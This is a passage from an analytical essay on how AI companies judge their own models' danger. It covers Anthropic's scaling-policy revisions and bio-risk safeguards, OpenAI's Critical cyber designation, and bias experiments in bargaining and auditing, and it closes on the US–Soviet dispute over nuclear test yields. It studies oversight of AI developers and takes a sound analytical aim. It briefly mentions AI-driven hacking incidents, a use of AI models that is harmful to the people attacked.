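In one test described in the model's system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model), volunteers drafted a plan for acquiring such a weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The groups were small, and having a good plan is far from having a weapon. The company's critics would probably have failed if they had been required to prove that the model was dangerous, but Anthropic had to prove that it wasn't, so the company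 applied the safeguards.

The safeguards included classifiers (separate AI models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content) and limits on how fast data can leave the company's servers, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a model. Karnofsky, who advised on the work, thinks that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without the policy. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and a published goal gave them a reason to. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

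Version 2.2 took effect eight days before the release. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. The new version also excluded other sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to show that such an employee couldn't steal a model. The company argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people bypassing a model's filters, which it considered more likely than theft, and that very few employees could steal a model.

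That is a respectable argument. Karnofsky has also said that stopping technically skilled employees who already had authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. The company may have reconsidered the threat and then changed the standard, or it may have noticed that it couldn't meet the standard and then reconsidered the threat. Outsiders can't tell which from the published text, and the people involved may not be sure either.

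### The grey zone

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026, more than nine months after the decision, that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. It had made a considerable effort to find out, including a well-funded randomised trial. He calls this the "grey zone", where a company can't make a good case that the risk is low and nobody can persuade most people that it is high.

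Karnofsky had not expected this gap. The original idea assumed something like a single line, which a model would cross early enough for the developer to prevent serious harm, but with evidence clear enough to persuade governments to act. He now thinks the gap may be vast and that companies will spend a long time in it. During that time, whichever side bears the burden of proof will lose the argument, whether or not the model is dangerous.

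Karnofsky did not name the trial, but it is very probably the one Hong and colleagues (2026) reported the same month in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which appears to be the only published randomised trial of its kind. The match is not confirmed, because he called the results forthcoming when the paper was only just appearing.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their main measure in advance and assessed the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

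In the AI group, four of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the whole workflow, which was the main measure, compared with five of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent, but even this fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

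A company that wanted to release a model and a government worried about it could both quote the paper without misrepresenting it. The company could cite the main measure, on which the AI group did slightly worse. The government could cite the four tasks out of five on which the AI group did better, and add that participants with AI tended to get further even when they failed a task.

The trial was also too small to settle the matter. With about 76 people in each group and a success rate near 6.6 percent without AI, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if AI raises the rate to about 22 percent. They could easily miss a doubling, which might matter a great deal for a weapon that can kill millions. By the time the paper appeared, developers had also released more capable models than the ones in the trial. A larger trial would give a more precise estimate, but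 it would take longer, so the models would be further out of date when it ended.

### Pressure on the people who assess the risk

Anthropic expected harder decisions to follow. Its policy set two thresholds above those it was dealing with in 2025, one for helping state weapons programmes and one for dramatically accelerating AI research. Company leaders thought a model might well reach them within two years. The policy was vague about what the company would then have to do, but staff generally understood that it would have to protect its models against theft by hostile governments.

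Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the abilities in question or that the safeguards would be strong enough. A contrary finding could have badly damaged the company and, he thought, would have done the public little good. Even so, he doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

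Karnofsky works at Anthropic, led the drafting of version 3.0 and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. His description of the pressure is believable partly because it embarrasses his employer, although it also supports the change he was defending. His assurance that nobody gave way to the pressure is weaker evidence, because on Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people who had given way would sincerely believe they hadn't.

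The consequences of finding that a model has reached a danger threshold can affect the finding itself. Suppose a company puts the loss from releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards at 10. If the safeguards are ready and declaring the threshold reached means a loss of only 1, the company should declare it whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10 percent. If declaring it means a long pause and a loss of 6, the chance must exceed 60 percent. Staff who put the chance at 30 percent would declare the threshold reached in the first case but not in the second, on identical evidence.

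It is reasonable to consider costs when deciding what to do, but under the old policy a finding of fact triggered the pause, so anyone who thought a pause would be a mistake had a reason to dispute the finding. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy. Williams and Freund, who largely accept the company's justification, add that undeclared thresholds could give outsiders a misleading picture of the risk.

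The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In version 1.0, it applied only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the clause in version 2.0. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

Williams and Freund think this clause would have created a different temptation. To use it, Anthropic would have had to argue that its model added little to an existing danger, and it would have had a reason to argue this even if the model added a lot. The company could thus have avoided a pause by interpreting either its test results optimistically or its competitors' conduct pessimistically.

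### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that at each threshold every developer make a strong argument that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. It does not promise to meet that standard alone, because a careful developer that stopped while others continued would lose influence and leave the least careful developers to set the pace.

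Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, estimating the danger from its models and explaining why it is going ahead. Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest because their writers no longer have to reach a particular conclusion to avoid a pause.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, approve each report and decide what follows. If the company goes ahead largely because its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect part of its board. The temptation that Williams and Freund saw in the escape clause therefore remains, though people within the company's governance act as a check. An outside firm reviews once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not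 whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is clear or strong. It added in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

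### Moving the threshold

A company can also revise the threshold, and Anthropic has repeatedly changed the one for AI research. Before version 3.0, that threshold had two levels, and a model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but conceded that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed the lower level and kept only the higher one, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

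This looks like weakening a rule just before it would have applied. In Anthropic's defence, it had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models whether or not they had reached the lower level, so it was doing much of what the threshold would have required without having to decide whether a model had crossed it. But it had also promised to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks once a model crossed that level, and it dropped that promise.

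The remaining threshold was also ambiguous, because it could refer to researchers' productivity or to the rate of progress. If AI tools double researchers' productivity, progress may still speed up by much less, because experiments also need computing power. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant progress. If a model generation normally brings a ninefold gain in a year from more computing power and better methods together, doubling the rate means fitting two years' gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The company also added a second way to cross the threshold, which is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

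The July revision added a second baseline for judging AI progress. Suppose AI abilities have been growing by 10 points a year on some index, and that growth would now slow to 5 without help from AI but stays at 10 with it. Under version 3.1, Anthropic compared actual progress with what it would expect without AI. Progress in this example is double that rate, so the first part of the test would be met. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. Growth here is no faster than before, so the threshold would not be met.

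Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend does not indicate. The new baseline also requires less guesswork, because it uses recorded past progress instead of a hypothetical estimate of progress without AI. But the change made the threshold harder to reach, and it took effect only a week before the assessment date in the company's next Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger from the models assessed in that report was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

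Some revisions favour the company less clearly. The version 3.0 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Since version 3.3, a model has had to be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which makes the threshold harder to meet. But the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, whereas before it had to be capable of far more.

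### Rigid rules and vague ones

Many critics of version 3.0 want companies to bind themselves as tightly as possible. They expect a company to do the wrong thing when the time comes, and think a vague policy leaves more room for motivated reasoning. Karnofsky accepts this concern but argues that AI changes quickly and nobody can foresee which commitments will turn out to be wise. He thinks a rigid rule may force a company to assign its best people to a measure that no longer matters, and that staff who find a rule unreasonable tend to satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose. He would have companies set ambitious but achievable goals and rely on the prospect of public embarrassment to push them to meet those goals.

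The security requirement is his best example. The RAND Corporation reported that no one could yet achieve the highest level of protection for AI models, which would be strong enough to stop the most capable governments. Promising something like it by a deadline outside the company's control amounted to promising to stop.

Critics reply that the company was meant to stop. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have pushed governments to act, but that a report admitting a high risk while defending a release will not have the same effect. Others argue that if no company commits to proving its models are safe, releasing them without proof becomes normal.

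Karnofsky believes that a company that paused in the grey zone would look deluded, and that some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, at least for now. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They prefer honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep, but they note Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

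In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed the "LeCun test" for whether a policy of this kind is tight enough. It is named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who dismisses most fears of catastrophe. A policy passes if another developer that adopted it as binding, and put someone in charge of it who thinks such fears are mostly nonsense, would still behave safely or at least fail in a way that everyone can see.

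A ceiling on training compute, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft treaty, takes almost no judgment to apply, because even a sceptic who thinks it absurd can count operations. Anthropic's current threshold for AI research depends far more on judgment. The person in charge has to decide whether it is plausible that AI caused much of the acceleration, and whether the trend seems likely to lead to more. A sceptic could sincerely answer no to both questions, and nobody could show that they had broken a rule.

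Karnofsky doesn't think a company's policy should have to meet such a standard. He thinks nobody understands these risks well enough to write rules that would work in the hands of people who don't care about them, and that the policies work mostly through employees who do care. That may be a fair defence of a voluntary policy at a company with many such employees, but an agreement between rivals can't rely on them. Each party would have to assume that officials on the other side will read the text without sympathy, which is roughly the situation Bowman asks us to imagine.

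### Thresholds that companies have declared

Companies have declared a threshold reached several times, so costly consequences do not always discourage unwelcome findings. Anthropic's decision of May 2025 is one example, and its classifiers have sometimes inconvenienced paying customers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi, who often criticises the company, accepts that its strict biological filters and its delay in releasing a model called Mythos were expensive, although he thinks other considerations forced it to act in several such cases.

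OpenAI went further in the summer of 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, as written in April 2025, has two main levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Reuters, it also paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

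This is evidence against the view that a company will always find its own models safe. OpenAI interrupted work on its most valuable product and let only a small group of testers use the full cyber abilities. But it began releasing Astra to selected customers two days after the designation, so the finding did not prevent a launch. OpenAI would also have found a denial hard to defend after the AI-driven hacking incidents earlier in the year, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists among the reasons for public alarm. Kunda found that people give up a convenient conclusion when the evidence against it becomes overwhelming.

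In both cases the company could act without proving that its model was dangerous, because failing to rule the danger out was enough. It also had safeguards it could put in place while staying in business. No company appears to have declared a threshold reached when doing so would have required it, under its own rules, to pause for months or years.

Anthropic's latest declaration came after it had removed that consequence. While preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, it warned in a filing that it might soon reach its threshold for AI research and admitted that it had not always noticed past accelerations at once, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. On 10 November it filed an amendment saying it had "met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*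 (Zinner, 2026) quotes the passage. The day before, in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. Since version 3.1, the threshold's definition has also covered acceleration that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed.

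Under version 3.4, the company's plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and outside review of its Risk Reports. They include a pause only if Anthropic is clearly in the lead or has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. Karnofsky had predicted that findings would be easier to make once they had less severe consequences, and this finding fits his prediction.

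Other explanations fit too. METR had published its review five days earlier. American law allows investors to sue over a prospectus that leaves out important facts, so a court, rather than Anthropic, might have made the final judgement about the company's evidence. The finding was also not necessarily bad for the share sale. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the race to self-improving AI, claims that Anthropic presents such AI to potential investors as its competitive advantage. If he is right, it had become in Anthropic's interest to declare the threshold reached.

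## Bargaining experiments: does paying for accuracy remove bias?

Nobody can rerun Anthropic's decisions with the company's interests reversed, so we can't tell from its record how much those interests affected its findings. Experimenters can come closer to such a test by randomly assigning people to opposing sides, giving both sides the same evidence and paying everyone to judge it correctly. If people still favour their own side, they probably aren't being deliberately dishonest, because that would cost them money.

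### The motorcycle case

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues, 1995), had 94 pairs of American students negotiate over a traffic accident. One student in each pair played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver who had hit him. Each read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and knew that the other had too. A Texas judge had also read the testimony and awarded $30,560, but the students didn't know the figure.

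The economist David Autor describes the rules in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Each student privately guessed the judge's award and earned a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of it. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. The driver began with $10 and gave up $1 for every $10,000 in damages. Each side owed $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes of delay. If they never agreed, the judge's award applied and each side owed $25,000 in fees, which left the motorcyclist with $5,560. A student who misjudged the case could therefore lose the bonus and much more in fees.

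When students learned their role before reading the testimony, the motorcyclists guessed about $18,600 more than the drivers on average. Two guesses more than $10,000 apart can't both be within $5,000 of the award, so at least one student in a typical pair was bound to miss the bonus. About 72 percent of these pairs settled. Other students learned their role only after reading the testimony and guessing, and 94 percent of those pairs settled. Their guesses still differed by about $6,900, but this could only be chance, since no one knew their role when guessing.

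McAdams (1998), a law professor who reviewed this research, reports that motorcyclists in the group's first study, from 1993, guessed $14,527 more than drivers. Pairs with large gaps settled less often, but stubbornness might have led people both to guess high and to refuse to settle. The later experiment addressed this doubt by changing the order. Chance alone decided who knew their role while reading, so stubbornness can't explain the difference in its results. Autor's notes suggest that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

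The original estimate, a drop of 22 percentage points in the settlement rate, is probably too high. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements were again rarer when participants knew their role first, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. The paper still calls the replication successful, because the result went in the same direction and seemed to arise from participants giving more weight to arguments for their own side.

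Better evidence that a role affects what people predict comes from Spamann (2020), *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, which used a classroom exercise with 391 students at two American law schools. In groups of three, two students argued opposite sides of a real insider-trading case and the third acted as the judge. Afterwards they predicted anonymously who would win in the Supreme Court. About 50 percent of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20 percent of their opponents and 40 percent of the judges. Most had received their role less than 40 minutes earlier. The effect appeared in all six semesters of the exercise.

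Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because the bias persists after the role ends, when the students no longer have a reason to favour a side. The bias may come from building a consistent argument. If so, a safety analyst who has spent months arguing that a model is harmless might still be biased toward that conclusion even after the company stopped caring about the answer. However, the average bias is weak evidence about any one person. Spamann points out that a gap of 30 percentage points is consistent with 70 percent of the students having no bias.

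*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a study that found a similar pattern in real pay negotiations. Teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania each tended to choose comparison districts that supported their own view of fair pay. Autor cautions that some of the answers in the study may have been strategic. An AI company has similar freedom when it chooses a baseline for its tests.

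### Warning people, or making them list their weaknesses

Warnings don't seem to help much. In one experiment that Babcock and Loewenstein reviewed, telling participants about the bias before they bargained changed neither the size of the bias nor the number of settlements. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Spamann showed a random half of the students in two semesters a reminder to answer as neutral observers. The reminder had no detectable effect, but the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable one.

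Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked far better. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the motorcycle case to 49 pairs of business students and asked about half of the pairs to make this list before guessing the award. The two sides' guesses differed by an average of $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it. Nine of the 26 pairs without a list failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs that made a list.

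This experiment was small, and its instructions may partly explain the result. The experimenters told motorcyclists that judges often award less than they expect, and told drivers the opposite, so a student could have adjusted the guess without thinking about the evidence any differently. Still, the plain warning had failed, and Babcock and colleagues cite other research in which people became less overconfident after listing arguments against their own predictions.

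Party B from the first section, which explained away three successful intrusions, could also list the weaknesses in its case. It might note that all three explanations favoured B, and that nobody had looked as hard for faults in the 17 failed attempts, some of which might have succeeded if the equipment had worked properly.

The students' lists were private, so nobody had a reason to leave anything out. If B had to send its list to a rival, its lawyers would probably remove the most damaging points. An agreement could require each party to write such a list and keep it confidential, but then nobody outside could tell whether the party had taken it seriously. Independent reviewers could write their own list if they had access to all the test records.

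### Valuing a company for a client

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked whether people can argue for a client and then set the client's interest aside. They divided 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers gave public opinions on its value, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

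Each adviser also made an estimate that only the experimenters would see, and the experimenters asked for an assessment "as impartial as you can make it". Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an adviser whose private estimate came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3.

The advisers' private estimates still favoured their own clients, much as their public opinions did. If the advisers had been knowingly exaggerating, they could have stopped in private and collected the money for accuracy. Moore and colleagues conclude that the advisers believed their biased assessments. The finance magazine CFO describes a similar simulation in which students acting as the seller's auditors valued a company 30 percent higher than other groups did, despite a reward for accuracy.

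Professional training doesn't seem to remove the effect either. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases that accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Auditors who imagined working for the company in question approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The first group also valued the disputed items more favourably, but that difference could have been due to chance. These auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

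### When small payments do work

Two studies published in 2015 seem to contradict this. American surveys often find that Democrats and Republicans disagree about facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, John Bullock and colleagues offered some respondents a small payment for each correct answer, and the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. When they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80 percent. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found in *You Cannot Be Serious* that payments roughly halved partisan gaps in answers about the economy.

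Much of the original disagreement was apparently cheerleading. A Republican who knows, or could easily guess, that unemployment fell under a Democratic president may still tell a survey that it rose, because that answer supports their party and there is no penalty for being wrong. Once a wrong answer costs money, they say it fell. The payment has changed what they say, but perhaps not what they believe. The extra effect of paying for "don't know" suggests that other respondents had no firm belief.

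Students in the motorcycle case had less reason for cheerleading, because they guessed in private and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They had no official figure to remember, so they had to weigh conflicting testimony and predict a stranger's judgement. The bonus couldn't give them information they didn't have. Their guesses were biased, even though they hoped those guesses would earn the bonus.

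If this explanation is right, paying for accuracy will remove exaggeration but leave sincere bias in place. A company that publicly calls its model safe while privately thinking it dangerous may change its statement if accuracy is paid for, but one that has persuaded itself the model is safe will repeat the same statement and expect to be paid. The two kinds of study also differ in their tasks, since the survey questions had known answers, whereas the bargaining and valuation tasks were ambiguous by design. Ambiguous test results from an AI model are more like the accident testimony than the unemployment rate.

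The bonuses in the bargaining and valuation experiments were only $1 and $3, so perhaps larger ones would have removed the bias. Peter Schwardmann and colleagues tested this in *Self-Persuasion* (2022), at international debating competitions where the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters became more likely to believe factual claims that supported their assigned side, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy. Paying ten times as much didn't remove the effect, nor did hearing both sides' arguments for an hour. But the effect was smaller than in laboratory studies.

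In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi very high rewards for avoiding common reasoning errors. The students took about 40 percent longer to answer but did little or no better. The errors didn't involve taking sides, so the result is only indirect evidence about motivated reading, but it suggests that people who can't see a mistake won't correct it just by trying harder.

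Real lawsuits involve larger sums and professional advice. Kiser, Asher and McShane, in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, examined 2,054 cases in which both sides turned down a settlement and went to arbitration or trial. They compared the rejected offers with the eventual awards and found frequent errors on both sides. Because the sample contains only cases that failed to settle, it probably overstates how often litigants misjudge their prospects. Even so, the errors show that the prospect of a large financial loss and a lawyer's advice don't reliably prevent such misjudgments.

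### Would a party buy unbiased advice?

An economist might accept all of this and still expect penalties to work. People can't correct a bias they don't notice, but they can pay somebody else to look for it. Under strict liability, a party pays for its errors whatever it intended or believed. A party that expects to pay for its honest mistakes should want to find them first, much as a house buyer pays for a survey before signing.

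Strict liability gives a sincere party a reason to change its behaviour as soon as it admits that it could be mistaken. This makes the argument stronger than the deterrence condition for a compute treaty, which gave such a party no reason to change.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to continue training after an ambiguous test. Continuing is worth G. If the model does have the forbidden ability, the company faces a penalty F, which it will actually pay with probability r. Independent advice costs k and always gives the right answer, and the company stops if the answer is bad. Let s be the company's own estimate of the chance that the model has the ability. The expected results are:

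- continue without advice: G − srF
- buy advice first: (1 − s)G − k

Buying advice is better than continuing without it when

s(rF − G) > k.

With illustrative values of G = 10, F = 100, k = 2 and r = 1, advice is worth buying whenever s is above 2/90, or about 2.2 percent, so even a company that is 95 percent sure its model is below the threshold should buy it. If r falls to 0.2, s must exceed 20 percent. If r falls to 0.1, the expected penalty no longer outweighs the gain from continuing, so the company has no reason to buy advice, however unsure it is.

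None of the experiments above offered to sell participants advice, so they don't test this argument directly. But they are relevant to its assumptions that the truth will come out in time, that somebody can collect the penalty, and that the party suspects its own bias.

In the motorcycle case the ruling arrived within the hour, but the truth about an AI model may take years to emerge, if it ever does. A model could be capable of helping someone build a biological weapon without anyone ever using it to try, so years without an attack wouldn't prove that releasing it was safe. An attack could prove that it was unsafe, but far too late for the agreement's purpose. A manager who expects to leave the company before the truth emerges also has less reason to worry about the penalty.

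Collecting the penalty is a separate problem. A company can't pay more than it owns. If a catastrophe did 50 times as much damage as the company was worth, the company would bear at most 2 percent of the cost, and its managers might ignore the rest. A state has more money, but other states can't easily make it pay, especially if it has a veto like the one in the MIRI draft. Parties could deposit money in advance or buy insurance. An insurer would have its own reason to pay for an honest assessment, but it would have no past catastrophes to base a premium on, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too.

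The third requirement is the hardest to create by treaty. The company itself estimates s, its chance of being wrong, and the bias that affects its reading of the test also affects that estimate. With r at 1, a company that put s at 1 percent would refuse the advice, because 0.01 × 90 is 0.9 and the advice costs 2. It would refuse even if the true chance were 30 percent. In the model in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, a theoretical paper, talks break down when the person making an offer doesn't understand their own bias. The students who heard about the bias and attributed it only to their opponents fit that description.

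Advice that a party buys for itself may also be biased. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on how lawyers decide whether to settle, cites evidence that psychologists given the same facts assign a criminal defendant a higher risk score when they believe the prosecution, rather than the defence, has hired them. A company confident in its own reading is also likely to consider an adviser who agrees with it more competent. A field experiment on pollution auditors, described in a later section, tested what happens when somebody other than the company chooses and pays the auditor. According to a summary on the Management And Accounting Web, an article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that penalties are not the solution to bias in company audits, and that stricter accounting standards wouldn't help much either, because very little ambiguity is enough to produce biased judgements.

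Strict liability could work for a limit on training compute. Inspectors could recount the operations from a developer's logs within weeks, and the developer could place a deposit with a neutral bank before starting. A company unsure whether generating practice answers counts as training would then have good reason to ask for a ruling first, even if it didn't suspect itself of bias.

To check a company's judgement about a capability threshold, the parties would first need an agreed answer to compare it with. They could agree to treat an independent panel's finding on a fixed date as the truth, like the judge's award in the motorcycle case. Nobody could prove what fair damages were in that case, but everyone knew that the judge's figure existed and would apply. The students still misjudged the figure in their own favour, even though they faced fees they couldn't avoid. A panel would therefore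 do more good by ruling before the company continues training than by penalising it afterwards.

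## The dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests, 1974–1990

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were still hoping to ban all nuclear tests. Some on-site inspections seemed necessary because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States held out for seven. The United States had asked for about 20 a few years earlier, but lowered its demand partly because seismologists had found fewer Soviet earthquakes that might be mistaken for tests, and partly because it wanted a treaty. According to a study from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Soviet government thought that inspection without disarmament amounted to espionage. That summer the two governments and Britain settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

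In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, and then argued until 1990 about whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit. The argument was about how to interpret seismic recordings of the tests. Nobody doubted that the tests had taken place, because seismometers around the world had recorded every large Soviet explosion.

### The 150-kiloton limit

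Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1974. The treaty barred both countries from testing weapons with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons, more than ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the American arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, then raised it to 150 at the secretary of defense's insistence. Seismologists outside the Soviet Union could have monitored compliance with any of the three limits.

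Weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly, so the negotiators agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They did not say how large a slight breach could be. The Senate didn't approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they were observing it from 1976.

### From ground motion to kilotons

American analysts relied mainly on P waves, the fast compression waves that pass through the Earth's interior and reach instruments thousands of kilometres away. They measured the height of the wave, adjusted it for distance and took the logarithm to get a magnitude, m. They then converted magnitude into yield with a formula of this kind:

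m = a + b log Y

Y is the yield in kilotons, the logarithm is base 10, and a and b are constants that analysts fit to explosions of known yield, namely American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

Tests in Nevada were a poor guide to the size of tests at the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the Kazakh site is old, cold and solid, and transmits the wave well, so a bomb exploded there produces a stronger seismic signal than the same bomb would in Nevada.

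Washington kept its own constants secret, but seismologists commonly use these published ones, which derive from work by John Murphy, an American specialist:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A test at the treaty limit of 150 kilotons (log Y = 2.18) has a magnitude of 5.68 in Nevada and 6.08 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who records 6.08 for a test in Kazakhstan and applies the Nevada formula gets log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or about 470 kilotons, so a legal test would appear to be about three times the limit.

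In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot under an Alaskan island where the rock also transmits seismic waves well. The Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

The remedy is to subtract a correction from the magnitude before converting it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, put the difference between the two sites at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. That range is wide enough to matter. With the constants above, and rounding to the nearest ten kilotons, the results are:

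| Correction subtracted | What a 150-kiloton Soviet test looks like | Largest Soviet test that looks legal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 470 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 260 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 110 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 200 |

If the correction is too small, an honest country looks like a cheat. If it is too large, a cheat looks honest.

### Half a correction

When the two countries began observing the 150-kiloton limit in 1976, the US Air Force unit that ran the monitoring network reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow denied the charge. In 1977 the unit's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the data indicated, because it wanted to be fairly sure it did not underestimate the size of Soviet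 tests.

That roughly corresponds to the 0.2 row of the table. A Soviet test exactly at the limit would still have looked like 260 kilotons, and Moscow would have had to stay below about 80 kilotons to appear compliant. A government can reasonably prefer a false alarm to a missed breach, but the panel built that preference into the measurement, where senior officials could easily mistake it for a fact about the explosion. It would have been clearer to report the most likely yield with its margin of error and let officials decide how cautious to be.

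Later panels repeatedly advised a larger correction, and the government raised it several times. In August 1985 the House Committee on Foreign Affairs and the House intelligence committee asked the director of the CIA for studies of how the government estimated Soviet yields (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 1985). Early the next year the CIA changed its official method. Press reports at the time said the change would lower the estimates for large Soviet tests by about 20 percent. A cut of that size would reduce the 260 kilotons in the example above to about 210, which is still far over the limit.

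Despite the change, President Reagan's report to Congress in March 1987 repeated his administration's long-standing charge that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Analysts who favoured a larger correction were also working at a time of political pressure on the CIA. In the summer of 1986, Gordon (1986) described in the *New York Times* how conservatives had long accused the agency of understating the Soviet threat and were still trying to influence it.

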